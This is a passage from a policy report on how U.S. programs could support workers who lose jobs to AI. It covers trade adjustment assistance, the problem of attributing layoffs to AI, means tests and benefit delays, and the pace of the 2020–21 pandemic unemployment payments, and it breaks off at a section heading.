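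In a simplified example, investigator A approves 80 percent of petitions and investigator B approves 60 percent. Because cases are assigned at random, the two sets of workers should be alike on average. If A's workers later earn $2,000 more on average, the gain must come from the 20 percent who were approved only because A handled their petition. Dividing $2,000 by 0.2 gives an average gain of $10,000 for those workers.

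Hyman found that retraining through TAA raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. Retrained workers were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job opportunities. The annual gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman estimated that the program was worth its cost to society, the opposite of the 2012 result.

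Hyman's method is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't depend on finding unemployed people who resemble TAA participants. But the estimate comes from borderline petitions, on which investigators disagreed, and workers in clear-cut cases could have gained more or less. It also comes from decades in which a displaced machinist could retrain for a growing occupation. If AI reaches the new occupation soon after workers retrain, the gains will fade faster.

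The study is also evidence against requiring proof of why a job was lost. Its method works only because similar groups of workers got different decisions depending on who reviewed their petitions.

### Can anyone name AI as the cause?

TAA investigators had a fairly concrete question to answer, since imported goods pass through customs and a factory in Mexico can be located. Job losses from AI are harder to trace, because a company may have an invoice for the software but no record of whose work it replaced.

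Suppose a medical billing company has 1,000 American employees. In the first quarter of 2027 it installs an AI system that cuts the labor needed for each bill by 30 percent. In the same quarter it loses a hospital chain as a customer, which reduces the number of bills by 20 percent. The company also moves 25 percent of its remaining work to the Philippines. It now needs 420 people in the United States (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), so it lays off 580. How many of them lost their jobs to AI?

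| Cause | Jobs lost if it were the only change | Jobs saved if only this change had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 300 | 180 |
| Lost customer | 200 | 105 |
| Work moved abroad | 250 | 140 |

AI alone would have eliminated 300 jobs, but if the company had made every change except the AI system, it would have kept only 180 more people. Both numbers are valid ways to count the jobs lost to AI. Neither column adds up to 580 because the changes overlap, since the company can't automate a job it has already moved to Manila.

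Who gets paid then depends on the legal wording. The 1962 law required imports to be the major cause of a layoff. If "major" means more than half, AI qualifies as the major cause by the first measure (52 percent of the layoffs) but not by the second (31 percent). Under the later phrase, "contributed importantly", AI would probably qualify by either measure, but so would the move abroad, so TAA could have certified the whole group without examining the software. The looser test is easy to apply, but it excludes few people.

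The causes may also be connected. If the hospital chain left because it had bought its own AI billing system, then AI also caused the lost sales, but it was AI used at a different company, and the billing firm may not know why its customer left. TAA had a rule for suppliers that gave investigators a percentage to check, and an AI program would need a similar rule for customers.

One advantage of certifying whole groups is that nobody has to work out which 180 or 300 of the 580 people lost their jobs to the software. But it works poorly when a firm lets three people go every month, and not at all when a firm simply stops hiring.

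### What employers disclose

The alternative to an investigation is to ask the employer. New York has done this since March 2025, on the form that companies file before a mass layoff. Companies can tick a box to say that technological innovation or automation was a reason, but none did in the first months after the question was added. Employers cite AI fairly often in public announcements, as the Challenger tally shows. Citing AI in an announcement can make a layoff look like good management, but on a government form it brings the employer no benefit and possibly bad publicity.

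Congress has considered making such reports mandatory. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). They would also report jobs created or left unfilled because of AI, and efforts to retrain staff (Print & Promo Marketing, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*). Counting unfilled jobs would be an improvement on counting only layoffs.

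The reports would arrive too late to decide anyone's benefits. The technology site Built In says they would be due 30 days after each quarter ends, so a company that dismissed someone on January 4, 2027 would have until April 30, nearly four months later. Employers would also still judge the cause of layoffs themselves. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, as bills like this one require.

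Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a less demanding bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, in April 2026. It would let companies volunteer data on which tasks they use AI for, where they use it, and how that changes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it. The data would be anonymous and aggregated, so it couldn't show whether a particular clerk lost her job to AI, though it might show which occupations are most exposed.

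No benefit depends on these reports now, and adding one would change what employers say. Wyden's proposals would fund worker assistance with a tax on data center operators. A company laying people off would therefore lose nothing by blaming AI, and doing so could get its staff up to 26 extra weeks of support. Employers in New York might then quickly start ticking the boxes they have left empty.

### How Transition Wages would choose

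The Senate Finance Committee says that Transition Wages is for workers displaced by "AI disruption". Blake describes it as help for people displaced by technological change, a larger group. A cashier who loses her job to self-checkout machines fits Blake's description but probably not the committee's. Neither says how an agency would test who qualifies, and that test will largely determine how fast and fair the program is.

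One option is to copy TAA and investigate each layoff. The draft guarantees 26 weeks of ordinary unemployment insurance, so a decision within 40 days would usually arrive before benefits ran out. The larger risk is a backlog, because investigators would get the most petitions when layoffs were heaviest.

Another option is to go by occupation. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending TAA to people who lose jobs to automation, based on a Labor Department list of affected occupations and information about the particular layoff. Leibenluft suggests making workers in high-risk occupations or industries automatically eligible once they lose their jobs. An agency could check an occupation in minutes. In the billing company, all the billing clerks would qualify and the receptionists would not, regardless of why each of them lost their job.

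The weakness of this approach is that the list could name the wrong occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, because AI would do the work. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A list drawn up then might have included radiologists and left out occupations that needed help. Officials would have to revise it often, and professions with lobbyists would want to be on it.

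The draft could also drop the question of why a job was lost and offer extra weeks of benefits to anyone laid off who enrolls in training. Leibenluft reports that President Nixon proposed something similar in 1973, when he wanted to phase out TAA and pay more generous unemployment benefits to all workers.

### The argument over asking for a cause

The best argument for a cause test is political. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974*, a 1980 working paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, states that one of TAA's goals is to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". People who expect compensation may be less inclined to block a change that helps the country as a whole. Studies that Leibenluft reviews offer some evidence for this. In the 2004 election, job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for the president's party more than other job losses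 did, and the effect was larger where the government had turned down more workers for TAA. Counties where more petitions succeeded were also less likely to ask for protection from imports. These studies compare places, which can differ in many other ways, but their findings fit this argument.

TAA's record also suggests that a strict test works less well politically than a generous one, since rejected petitions did nothing to reduce demands for protection. TAA was created as part of a bargain over trade, and its renewal later depended on trade deals. When those deals lost political support, the program lapsed too. Unions had by then long called it "burial insurance". An AI program passed in exchange for support for another AI law could end the same way.

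Another argument for limiting the aid to people laid off because of AI is cost. At $500 a week, 26 extra weeks come to $13,000 a person, or $1.3 billion for every 100,000 people who use them all. If AI caused one in ten of the layoffs among people who wanted to retrain, covering everyone in that group would cost ten times as much as covering only the AI cases. The Progressive Policy Institute, which has raised the idea of helping workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, concedes that it would take some budget thinking.

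There is also a case for targeting help at people with the most to lose. Trade-related layoffs seem to have done more harm than others in some respects, because they hit whole towns at once. A bookkeeper whose occupation is disappearing probably needs more help than one whose employer lost a contract. But an agency could find that out by checking whether bookkeepers are getting hired, without knowing why she lost her job.

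But a cause test treats similar people differently. Leibenluft points out that it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI far more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. Ordinary UI already pays higher earners more, up to the state maximum, and an AI supplement would widen the gap if office workers made most of the claims. The Economic Policy Institute describes the aim as reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". The Argument agrees, saying the country doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" when nobody yet knows whom AI will displace.

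A program that tests why a job was lost can wrongly pay people or wrongly refuse them, and TAA's administrators worried far more about wrongly paying them. Leibenluft thinks AI programs should do the opposite and accept that some aid will go to people who lost work for other reasons. That seems right when AI is eliminating jobs quickly. Someone who gets 26 weeks of support after a layoff that AI didn't cause still needed the money, whereas a family wrongly refused may lose its home before an appeal succeeds.

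Leibenluft proposes much better basic support for everyone who loses a job, and would keep a cause test only for extra support to people whose line of work has changed for good. For that extra support, the law would set a maximum number of days between layoff and approval, and help could start when an employer gives notice. Federal law already requires 60 days' warning of a mass layoff, longer than the 40 days TAA investigators had to decide a case in the program's last two decades. If investigators decided cases during the notice period, workers could have an answer before their jobs ended.

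Permanent funding would make such a deadline more realistic. In the 1980s, states had to apply every year for money to administer TAA, so they struggled to keep permanent staff who knew the program. The 1974 law provided for a trust fund that would grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into effect. A similar fund for AI could grow with job losses and draw on taxes on the firms that profit most.

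Leibenluft also wants workers to have more say in what happens to them. TAA asked people to choose a new career just after they had lost the old one, and some were too shaken to choose well. In the 1960s, unions and employers set up automation funds that labor, management and outside experts ran together. The fund at the meatpacker Armour did badly at first, then improved its mix of retraining and help with moving as its leaders saw what failed. Large training vouchers would in principle give workers more control, but Leibenluft is wary of them because for-profit colleges have a poor record.

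## Means tests and waiting lists after a sudden fall in income

A means test measures a household's income and, for some programs, its savings, so the agency doesn't need to know why someone lost a job. Checking these is easier than tracing a layoff to software, but the result depends on the period over which the agency measures income. Someone who earned $90,000 a year until June and almost nothing since would look poor if the agency counted only the latest month's income, but not if it counted the whole year's.

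### Which months count

SNAP, the food aid program, uses the applicant's income from the last 30 days, even if it was much higher in earlier months (Propel's *SNAP income limits by state (2026)*). Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, also uses current monthly income for new applicants. The health insurance marketplaces, where people without employer coverage buy private plans, base their subsidies on the income a household expects for the whole calendar year. Turner and Rosellini explain this difference between the two health programs in *Modified Adjusted Gross Income* (2026).

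Two other kinds of help are tied to tax returns. The earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, depends on a full year's income and arrives after the worker files a return the following year. Federal student aid is normally based on a return from two years before the course begins.

Suppose a single parent with a ten-year-old earns $90,000 a year, or $7,500 a month, and loses her job on June 30, 2026. She has $20,000 in savings and spends $5,000 a month, including $1,800 in rent. Her employer pays two months' severance, in July and August. Her state counts the severance as pay for those months, so she draws unemployment insurance from September through February. She receives the state's maximum benefit, which is the same as California's, $450 a week or about $1,950 a month. Her state has also expanded Medicaid to cover more adults.

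In September, her income depends on which program she applies to:

| Program | Income the test uses | Her figure |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP | Current month | $1,950 |
| Medicaid | Current month | $1,950 |
| Marketplace subsidy | Expected for all of 2026 | $67,800 |
| Earned income tax credit | All of 2026, after she files in 2027 | $67,800 |
| Student aid for 2026–27 | 2024 tax return | $90,000 |

The $67,800 consists of $45,000 in wages, $15,000 in severance and $7,800 in unemployment benefits. All of these programs count unemployment benefits as income. The tax credit also requires earnings from work, which unemployment benefits don't provide.

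### One household, month by month

| Period | Money coming in each month | SNAP with a $3,000 savings limit | SNAP without a savings limit | Health coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | $7,500 severance | Refused (income and savings) | Refused (income) | Marketplace plan, about $560 a month |
| September to mid-February | $1,950 UI | Refused (savings) | About $272 from October | Medicaid |
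| Late February | $1,950 UI | About $272 | About $272 | Medicaid |
| From March | Nothing | $562 | $562 | Medicaid |

The food aid figures use the limits and deductions in USDA's *SNAP* (2026), which took effect in October. Her monthly income of $1,950 is below the limit for a household of two, which is $2,345 before deductions. A standard deduction of $217 reduces her income to $1,733, and a $769 deduction for her high rent reduces it to $964. SNAP assumes a household can spend 30 percent of this on food, about $290, and subtracts that from the maximum benefit of $562.

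She qualifies for Medicaid in September, when her severance stops and her income falls below the limit. In states that expanded the program, the limit for adults is 138 percent of the poverty line, or about $2,490 a month for two people. If her employer had paid the whole $15,000 in July, Medicaid would have counted it only in that month, and she could have qualified in August. Until September she relies on the marketplace, where under the standard formula a household at her income is expected to pay roughly a tenth of its annual income toward a typical plan. She can manage that on severance, but it would take up 29 percent of her unemployment benefits.

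In a state that hasn't expanded Medicaid, she would have to pay it anyway. These states include Alabama, Florida, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Texas and Wyoming, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Parents there generally have to be much poorer than she is to get Medicaid. Her position could get worse in January, because the marketplaces generally give no subsidy to people who expect an annual income below the poverty line, about $21,600 for two. If all she can expect in 2027 is two months of UI, she would get neither Medicaid nor a subsidy. Her child would probably still qualify for public coverage.

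Even in states that expanded Medicaid, someone who takes a short contract after months without pay may earn too much that month for Medicaid and too little that year for a health insurance subsidy. Federal rules require Medicaid to cover people in this gap, as CBPP's *Improving SNAP and Medicaid Access* explains.

The tax credit and student aid help her even less. Her 2026 income is above the credit's limit of about $51,600 for a parent with one child. If she finds a job at $2,000 a month in April 2027, she should qualify for that year, but the money would come in early 2028, about 20 months after the layoff. If she goes back to college in the fall of 2027, the aid form will use her 2025 return and show a parent earning $90,000. The college's aid office can use her current income instead, but she has to ask, and the office decides case by case.

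Higher unemployment benefits can push a family over these limits. In New York, the same worker would get about $865 a week in UI, or $3,750 a month. That is above the SNAP limit of $3,607 for a household of two in Erie County, which includes Buffalo, so she would qualify for neither food aid nor Medicaid. She would still be much better off than on $450 a week. But part of any increase in UI, such as the one in Wyden's draft, would replace other aid, and some families would have to change health insurance.

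### Savings limits

The federal savings limit for SNAP is $3,000, or $4,750 if someone in the household is disabled or at least 60. In September the parent in the example has $20,000 in savings and is using about $3,050 of it a month. Her savings fall below $3,000 in the second half of February, nearly eight months after the layoff and about two weeks before her UI ends. By the time food aid starts, her savings can't cover a month's bills.

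Most states don't apply this limit strictly. Through a policy called broad-based categorical eligibility, a household can qualify for SNAP under looser rules if it receives even a minor service paid for by the cash welfare program, such as a pamphlet or access to a hotline. States can drop the savings limit and raise the income limit to as much as twice the poverty line, according to NPR's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026).

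In November 2026 the Department of Agriculture proposed to end this policy. It estimates that 6.3 million people would lose food aid and that the government would save more than $44 billion from 2027 to 2031, as Hooson (2026) reports in *New SNAP rule could see 6.3 million people lose benefits*. The full effect would come in 2029. State agencies would also have to check the savings of many more applicants.

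The department complains that people with millions of dollars in the bank and little regular income can get food aid. Romina Boccia of the libertarian Cato Institute told NPR that taxpayers should be the last resort for people who can't get through an emergency on their own. Poonam Gupta of the left-leaning Urban Institute replied that most recipients have modest savings, which keep them from falling deeper into poverty when they lose a job.

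Savings limits matter more to people who used to earn middle incomes than to the usual applicants. Equitable Growth cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 37 percent of respondents couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. A $3,000 limit hardly affects them. An accountant with years of savings could be out of work for most of a year before qualifying. Waiving the limit would give the parent in the example roughly $1,600 in food aid by the time her savings ran down. That is a modest cost to the government, but it wouldn't preserve much of her $20,000.

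Medicaid has no savings limit for most adults under 65. States can no longer impose one on them because the program moved to tax-based income rules, according to Health Reform: Beyond the Basics (2024). Many people don't know this. Even the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, in a column on AI and unemployment, says workers would have to spend all their savings to qualify. A laid-off professional who believes that may never apply.

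### When the budget is fixed

SNAP and Medicaid cover everyone who qualifies, so spending rises when incomes fall. But Congress provides a set sum each year for housing vouchers, childcare subsidies and training grants, and agencies help people until the money runs out.

Housing vouchers pay the part of a tenant's rent above roughly 30 percent of their income. Only about one in four households that qualify for federal rental help get it. Families who get a voucher have typically waited about two and a half years, and many local agencies have closed their waiting lists to new applicants.

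A wave of layoffs makes the wait for a housing voucher longer. Suppose a town's agency has 10 vouchers to reassign each year and 25 families on its list, so a new applicant waits two and a half years. If an insurer closes its office there and 50 more families join, the last of them waits seven and a half years. The agency may also have fewer than 10 vouchers to reassign, because each voucher costs more when existing tenants lose income, and the same budget then covers fewer families.

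About one in six children eligible for childcare subsidies under federal rules gets one. Waits vary from state to state, and some states stop enrolling new families when money is short. Parents generally have to be working, studying or in training. A parent who already has a subsidy keeps it for at least three months while looking for another job. But a parent who used to pay for childcare out of her salary may not be able to get a subsidy until she finds work, and without childcare she may struggle to get to an interview.

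The federal government gives states and local boards a fixed amount for job training each year. If a board has $1 million for grants of $5,000, it can train 200 people. If 600 laid-off clerks apply in January, 400 may have to wait until the new budget year in July, after their UI has run out. Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, don't run out this way. Since July 2026 they have also covered some short job-training courses, but they are based on the same two-year-old tax returns as other student aid.

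Cash welfare also has a fixed budget, with the basic federal grant to states at about $16.5 billion a year since 1996. NPR reports that the number of families receiving cash has fallen sharply as states spend more of the money on services.

### What the 2025 budget law changed

Adults who are able to work and have no young children can get only three months of SNAP benefits in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The July 2025 budget law raised the upper age for this rule to 64. Parents used to be exempt if they had a child under 18, but the child must now be under 14. The law also ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who have left foster care.

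People who receive UI and meet its job-search rules remain exempt, so the time limit affects displaced workers mainly after their UI ends. If the parent in the example had a fifteen-year-old, she could get SNAP from March to May 2027 and would then lose it unless she found about 20 hours of work or training a week. The law also made the limit harder to suspend, and states can now generally do so only where unemployment is above 10 percent. AI could eliminate most of a city's bookkeeping jobs without bringing its unemployment rate anywhere near that.

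Participation in SNAP fell from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office expected. The decline was steepest in Arizona, where about half of recipients left the program. State officials told ABC News that this happened because the state had difficulty putting the new requirements in place. AP (2026) lists administrative backlogs among the reasons for the national decline, along with the work rules and stricter checks.

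The Trump administration disputes that the law caused the decline in SNAP participation. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the cuts, argues that the job market can't explain it, because unemployment stayed near 4 percent while participation fell in almost every state. *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom* (Castro, 2026) reports the center's estimate that 2 million children lost benefits. Children don't have to meet the work requirement, so many of them probably lost benefits because of a parent's case.

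Medicaid's first national work requirement is about to start. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the program, requires certain adults covered through the Medicaid expansion to complete 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. The expansion covered nearly 20 million people in 2025. People can instead meet the requirement with an income of $580 a month, and parents of a child aged 13 or younger are exempt (Paluzzi (2026), in *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027*). If states count unemployment insurance toward the $580, most recipients would meet the requirement while their benefits lasted, since even Mississippi's maximum benefit is about $1,000 a month.

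States generally had to start Medicaid work requirements by January 1, 2027, but the government announced in November that they could wait until July to refuse or end coverage for people who don't comply. States must still check compliance in the meantime, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). They must also review each person's eligibility twice a year instead of once.

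The timing of Medicaid's work requirement check could hurt laid-off workers. States can require new applicants to show that they met the requirement in the one to three months before they applied. Someone who applies right after a layoff has recent work to show, but someone who waits for two months of severance to end may not. A person refused on these grounds can't get a marketplace subsidy either. States can ask to excuse people in counties where unemployment is at least 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower.

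CMS expects 15 percent of enrollees to lose coverage, including 6 percent because of paperwork, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If that applied to all 20 million, 3 million people would lose insurance, 1.2 million of them for administrative reasons. The government argues that the rule will move people into jobs. A federal study cited by the California Hospital Association found that it could reduce the number of people in poverty by as much as 2.9 million, depending on conditions such as whether jobs are available. Research on an earlier requirement in Arkansas found large losses of coverage and no measurable rise in employment. Sudden job loss from AI would make the federal estimate less plausible, because there would be fewer job openings.

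### Five weeks in Britain

The United Kingdom has combined six means-tested benefits into one, Universal Credit, which 6.3 million families receive. The government measures a family's income over a month, largely from a feed of payroll data, and pays about a week after the month ends. A worker laid off on June 30 who claims on July 1 would get her first payment around August 7. If her last wages arrive in July, that payment will be smaller, and possibly zero.

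The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Universal credit review* (2026) explains that the delay, which comes from paying in arrears, prevents the large overpayments and underpayments that were common under the older tax credits. Once someone is in the system, the benefit also rises quickly when their earnings fall.

People who can't wait for their first payment can borrow up to its full estimated amount from the government, interest-free, and they usually repay the loan over 24 months (Turn2us' *Support during the five week wait in England*). A family with an award of £1,200 a month could borrow £1,200 and then receive £50 a month less for two years. About a third of families on Universal Credit are repaying these loans.

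In 2024–25, 44 percent of new claimants didn't take the loan. Some have savings, but others dislike debt or don't hear about the loan in time. In research for the DWP, the department that runs the benefit, some claimants remembered learning about it only after they had claimed or after the first month. The IFS doubts that so many people are better off without an interest-free loan, since some fall behind on bills or borrow at interest instead. It suggests that the government could pay the loan automatically and let people opt out.

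Charities have for years documented hardship during the five-week wait. Trussell Trust's *#5weekstoolong* (2019), from the country's largest food bank network, found immediate financial distress both among people who took the advance loan and among those who didn't. The JRF, an anti-poverty foundation, estimated that year that two in five families due to move onto Universal Credit wouldn't be able to meet basic costs in the first five weeks. Advances have become more generous since Universal Credit began, so these findings may overstate the problem now. But the Child Poverty Action Group's *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) still calls the wait a major driver of debt and food bank use. All three organizations campaign against the wait, though the IFS, which doesn't, agrees that it is hard on people without savings.

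Britain's Universal Credit also has a savings limit. Families with more than £16,000 get nothing, and those with between £6,000 and £16,000 get a reduced amount. The £16,000 limit dates from April 2006 and would be more than £28,000 if it had kept up with inflation. A laid-off worker with £20,000 would have to spend a fifth of it before receiving any payment.

### The case for means tests, and how to speed them up

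The main argument for means tests is that universal payments cost far more. SNAP cost nearly $102 billion last year, or about $2,430 for each of the 42 million people it served in an average month. Paying that much to everyone aged 16 and over would cost about $670 billion. Means tests also direct money to people who are less likely to be able to buy food without it, which matters if AI enriches some households while it puts people in others out of work.

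Using current income would make the other programs faster. Student aid offices could do this automatically for anyone with an approved UI claim. The marketplaces are harder to change because they settle up at the end of the year, and people who earn more than they predicted may have to repay some of their subsidy. Measuring income over shorter periods also causes problems. About 10 percent of employees on Universal Credit get paid every four weeks, so once a year two paychecks fall in the same month and their benefit drops, sometimes to zero. Averaging income over several months would fix that, but the IFS notes that support would then rise much more slowly after a job loss.

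Savings limits could start later. Britain already waits until someone has been unemployed for nine months before applying its cap on a family's total benefits. A nine-month waiver of SNAP's savings limit would have covered the whole time the parent in the example couldn't get food aid because of her savings. It would also address most of Boccia's objection, since an unemployed millionaire could claim for nine months at most.

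Medicaid's retroactive coverage has traditionally paid medical bills from up to three months before an application, so a worker who went to the hospital before applying wasn't left with the debt. For applications from January 2027, the 2025 law shortens this period to one month for adults covered by the expansion and two months for most others. The shorter period is worse for displaced workers, who may not realize at first that they qualify.

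Edwards would enroll people in Medicaid when they apply for unemployment benefits, so they would not need a separate application. Working-age adults without disabilities are among the cheapest people to insure. Most well-paid workers in states like New York would be over the income limit while on UI, so Congress would have to exclude some or all of their benefits from the income test. The $600 a week that Congress added to UI in 2020 is a precedent. The Maryland Health Benefit Exchange told applicants to leave it out of their monthly income for Medicaid, although it still counted toward annual income for marketplace subsidies.

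None of this would shorten the waiting list for housing vouchers. Congress would have to let the voucher budget grow with the number of people who qualify, as it does for SNAP, or create a separate short-term rent payment for people who have just lost their income.

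## The unemployment programs Congress created in 2020 and 2021

In the spring of 2020, Congress set aside many of the usual rules about who can get income support, how much and for how long. The payments that followed are the best evidence of how fast American agencies can pay millions of people who have just lost their wages.

In the week ending March 7, 2020, Americans filed 211,000 new claims for unemployment insurance, a normal number. Two weeks later, as states closed businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19, they filed 3.3 million. They filed 6.6 million in each of the following two weeks, according to The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid Off Workers*. The previous weekly record was 695,000, set in October 1982. The unemployment rate rose from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in one month, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What did and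 didn't work in unemployment insurance during the pandemic*.

### Three programs in one law

President Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27, 2020, six days after the first week of mass claims ended. Besides checks for most households and money for businesses that kept their staff, the law created three temporary unemployment programs, which the federal government paid for and the states ran.

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered people whom regular UI excludes, such as freelancers, gig workers and people with too short a work record. They could get up to 39 weeks of benefits if they certified that they were out of work for a reason connected to COVID-19. Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation gave 13 more weeks to people who had used up their regular benefits. Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 a week to all of these benefits, including PUA, until late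 July 2020.

Congress set the supplement at $600 because that sum, added to the average state benefit, would replace the full average wage (Chicago Booth's *CARES Unemployment Payments Replaced Lost Wages, and Then Some*). Paying each person a percentage of their own wage would have been more precise, but the usual explanation for the flat sum is that many states' old computer systems could not calculate individual percentages quickly enough. The Government Accountability Office's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) found that states could adapt code from the 2007–2009 recession, when Congress had also added a weekly supplement and extra weeks of benefits. States had nothing comparable to adapt for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA).

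*COVID-19* (2021), the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit of how states set up the programs, measured how long each state took to make its first payment after the law passed. The totals in the table come from the Congressional Research Service and include the later extensions.

| Program | What it paid | Average time to first payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | $600, later $300 | 25 days (about April 21) | $444 billion |
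| PUA | Benefits for people outside UI | 38 days (about May 4) | $132 billion |
| Extra weeks | 13 weeks at first | 50 days (about May 16) | $85 billion |

States took between 3 and 111 days to pay their first Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claimant, and most people waited longer than their state's first claimant did. A freelancer whose work stopped in mid-March would typically have had to pay both April's and May's rent before her state began paying PUA.

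PUA was hard to build because states first had to establish that an applicant did not qualify for regular UI, and then had no employer's wage report from which to calculate a benefit. In doubtful cases, they made applicants file a regular claim and wait for the answer. Most states at first paid everyone the minimum, and most of those had still not raised payments to the correct amount when GAO examined them, CBS News reported. The low payments mattered less while recipients were also getting the extra $600. Once that stopped, a self-employed designer who had earned a good living could be left with the lowest benefit her state offered.

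The Inspector General called a wait of more than 30 days unreasonable because it is longer than a normal billing cycle. Labor Department officials replied that a swift launch of a new benefit program normally takes 30 to 48 months. Both points are fair, since the states did in weeks what usually takes years, but that was still too slow for households without savings.

### How far payment times fell

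Regular UI, which needed no new rules, also slowed down. Of the 11.8 million people who filed in March 2020, 14 percent were paid that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fraction of Jobless-Aid Claims Paid in March, New DOL Data Shows* (2020). Many had filed only days earlier, so the low average is unsurprising, but the share was 51 percent in Rhode Island and about 2 percent in Florida, Arizona, Indiana and Minnesota.

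In January 2020, about 93 percent of first payments arrived within 21 days, according to Labor Department data that NBC Chicago reported. *COVID-19* (2022), an audit by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that 67 percent were paid on time from April to June and 51 percent from July to September.

The summer figure was worse than the spring one, even though the largest wave of claims came in the spring, probably because of how states measure timeliness. Each month they look only at the first payments they made that month, as Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury explain in *Poor Performance as a Predictable Outcome* (2022). A claim filed in April and paid in August counted as late in August, and a claim that was still unpaid didn't count at all. The spring figure therefore made the agencies look better than they were, because it didn't yet include the people who waited longest.

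In the year to March 2021, only five of the 53 state and territorial agencies met the federal standard of paying 87 percent of claimants on time. Florida paid 39 percent on time and Hawaii 30 percent. South Dakota paid 98.0 percent within three weeks in January 2020 but 18.8 percent that October (Route Fifty's *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020)). Nationally, at least 6.2 million of the 29 million people eligible for regular UI waited a month or more for payment. One claimant had lost his home and his car by the time the money came. People who phoned for help waited up to three hours in some of the states GAO visited, and sometimes eight hours or more in Florida and Wyoming.

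Delays continued after the surge. In June 2021, 38 percent of new recipients had waited more than three weeks, and over 14 percent had waited at least 70 days, compared with fewer than 1 percent before the pandemic.

For years, state agencies had also been growing less able to pay on time when claims rose even moderately. Lachowska and colleagues compared each state's monthly timeliness with the number of first payments it made. A doubling of first payments was associated with a fall in the share paid on time of about 3 percentage points between 1997 and 2012, and about 7 points from 2013 to 2021. The extreme months of 2020 don't explain all of the change.

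### How the stimulus checks compared

The CARES Act also paid most adults up to $1,200, plus $500 for each child, whether or not they had lost work. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already had tax returns and bank details for most of them, and it started sending money 15 days after the law passed. Similar payments in 2008 took about ten weeks to begin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020).

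The IRS deposited almost 80 million Economic Impact Payments around April 15, 2020, about a week before the average state paid its first $600 supplement. By June 3 it had delivered 159 million payments worth $267 billion. *Economic Impact Payments* (Murphy 2021) estimated that the first wave contained 45 percent of the payments, that delivering 90 percent took almost four months, and that one in 20 eligible people still had not been paid after six months.

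People who earned too little to file a tax return had to wait at least two extra weeks for their payments, and about 12 million of them had to register first. By mid-to-late May, four in ten working-age adults below the poverty line had not reported getting a payment, compared with about two in ten other eligible adults, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*.

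The checks also missed some people who had just lost well-paid jobs, because the IRS based the amounts on income from 2019 or 2018. A single person who had earned $100,000 in 2019 and lost her job in March 2020 got no check that spring. She could claim the money only when she filed her 2020 tax return the following year.

The second round of checks went out much faster. Congress approved payments of up to $600 in December 2020, and the IRS sent 77 percent of them in the first wave and 90 percent in under three weeks. The same law renewed the unemployment programs, but the states were much slower to carry out the renewal.

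### What Congress's delays cost

Congress passed the CARES Act in days but took five months to replace its $600 weekly supplement, which ended with the week of July 25, 2020. A claimant with a state benefit of $300 went from $900 a week to $300. Opponents argued that the supplement discouraged people from working. Supporters wanted to keep it at $600, and a compromise of $400 failed in early August.

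On August 8, 2020, President Trump signed a memorandum creating Lost Wages Assistance, which used up to $44 billion of disaster relief money. It was supposed to pay an extra $400 a week, including $100 from the states. States said they didn't have the money, so the administration let them count benefits they were already paying toward their share, and a claimant could receive only $300. Anyone whose weekly benefit was below $100 got nothing, which left out some of the lowest earners. The program covered six weeks at most. Its funding ran out on September 5, when fewer than half of the states had started paying (Evermore 2026, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*).

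Negotiations continued through the autumn. The House passed a $2.2 trillion package on October 1, the White House offered $1.8 trillion, and the Senate's Republican leader wanted about $500 billion. All sides could see that millions of people would lose their benefits altogether at the end of December, but they still let the deadline arrive. Congress provided no supplement for 22 weeks, and Lost Wages Assistance covered at most six of them.

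President Trump signed an extension on December 27, within hours of the deadline. It renewed PUA and the extra weeks until mid-March and restored the supplement at $300. It also changed some rules, so states had to reprogram their systems before they could pay. A month later, nearly a quarter of states had not resumed federal payments, according to The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays*. Another twelve states had needed three weeks or more to restart PUA. The foundation estimated that unemployed workers went short by $17.6 billion in the first four weeks of January.

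The American Rescue Plan became law on March 11, 2021, three days before a third gap in the programs would have begun. It extended them until early September, when they ended for good.

### More money than the old job paid

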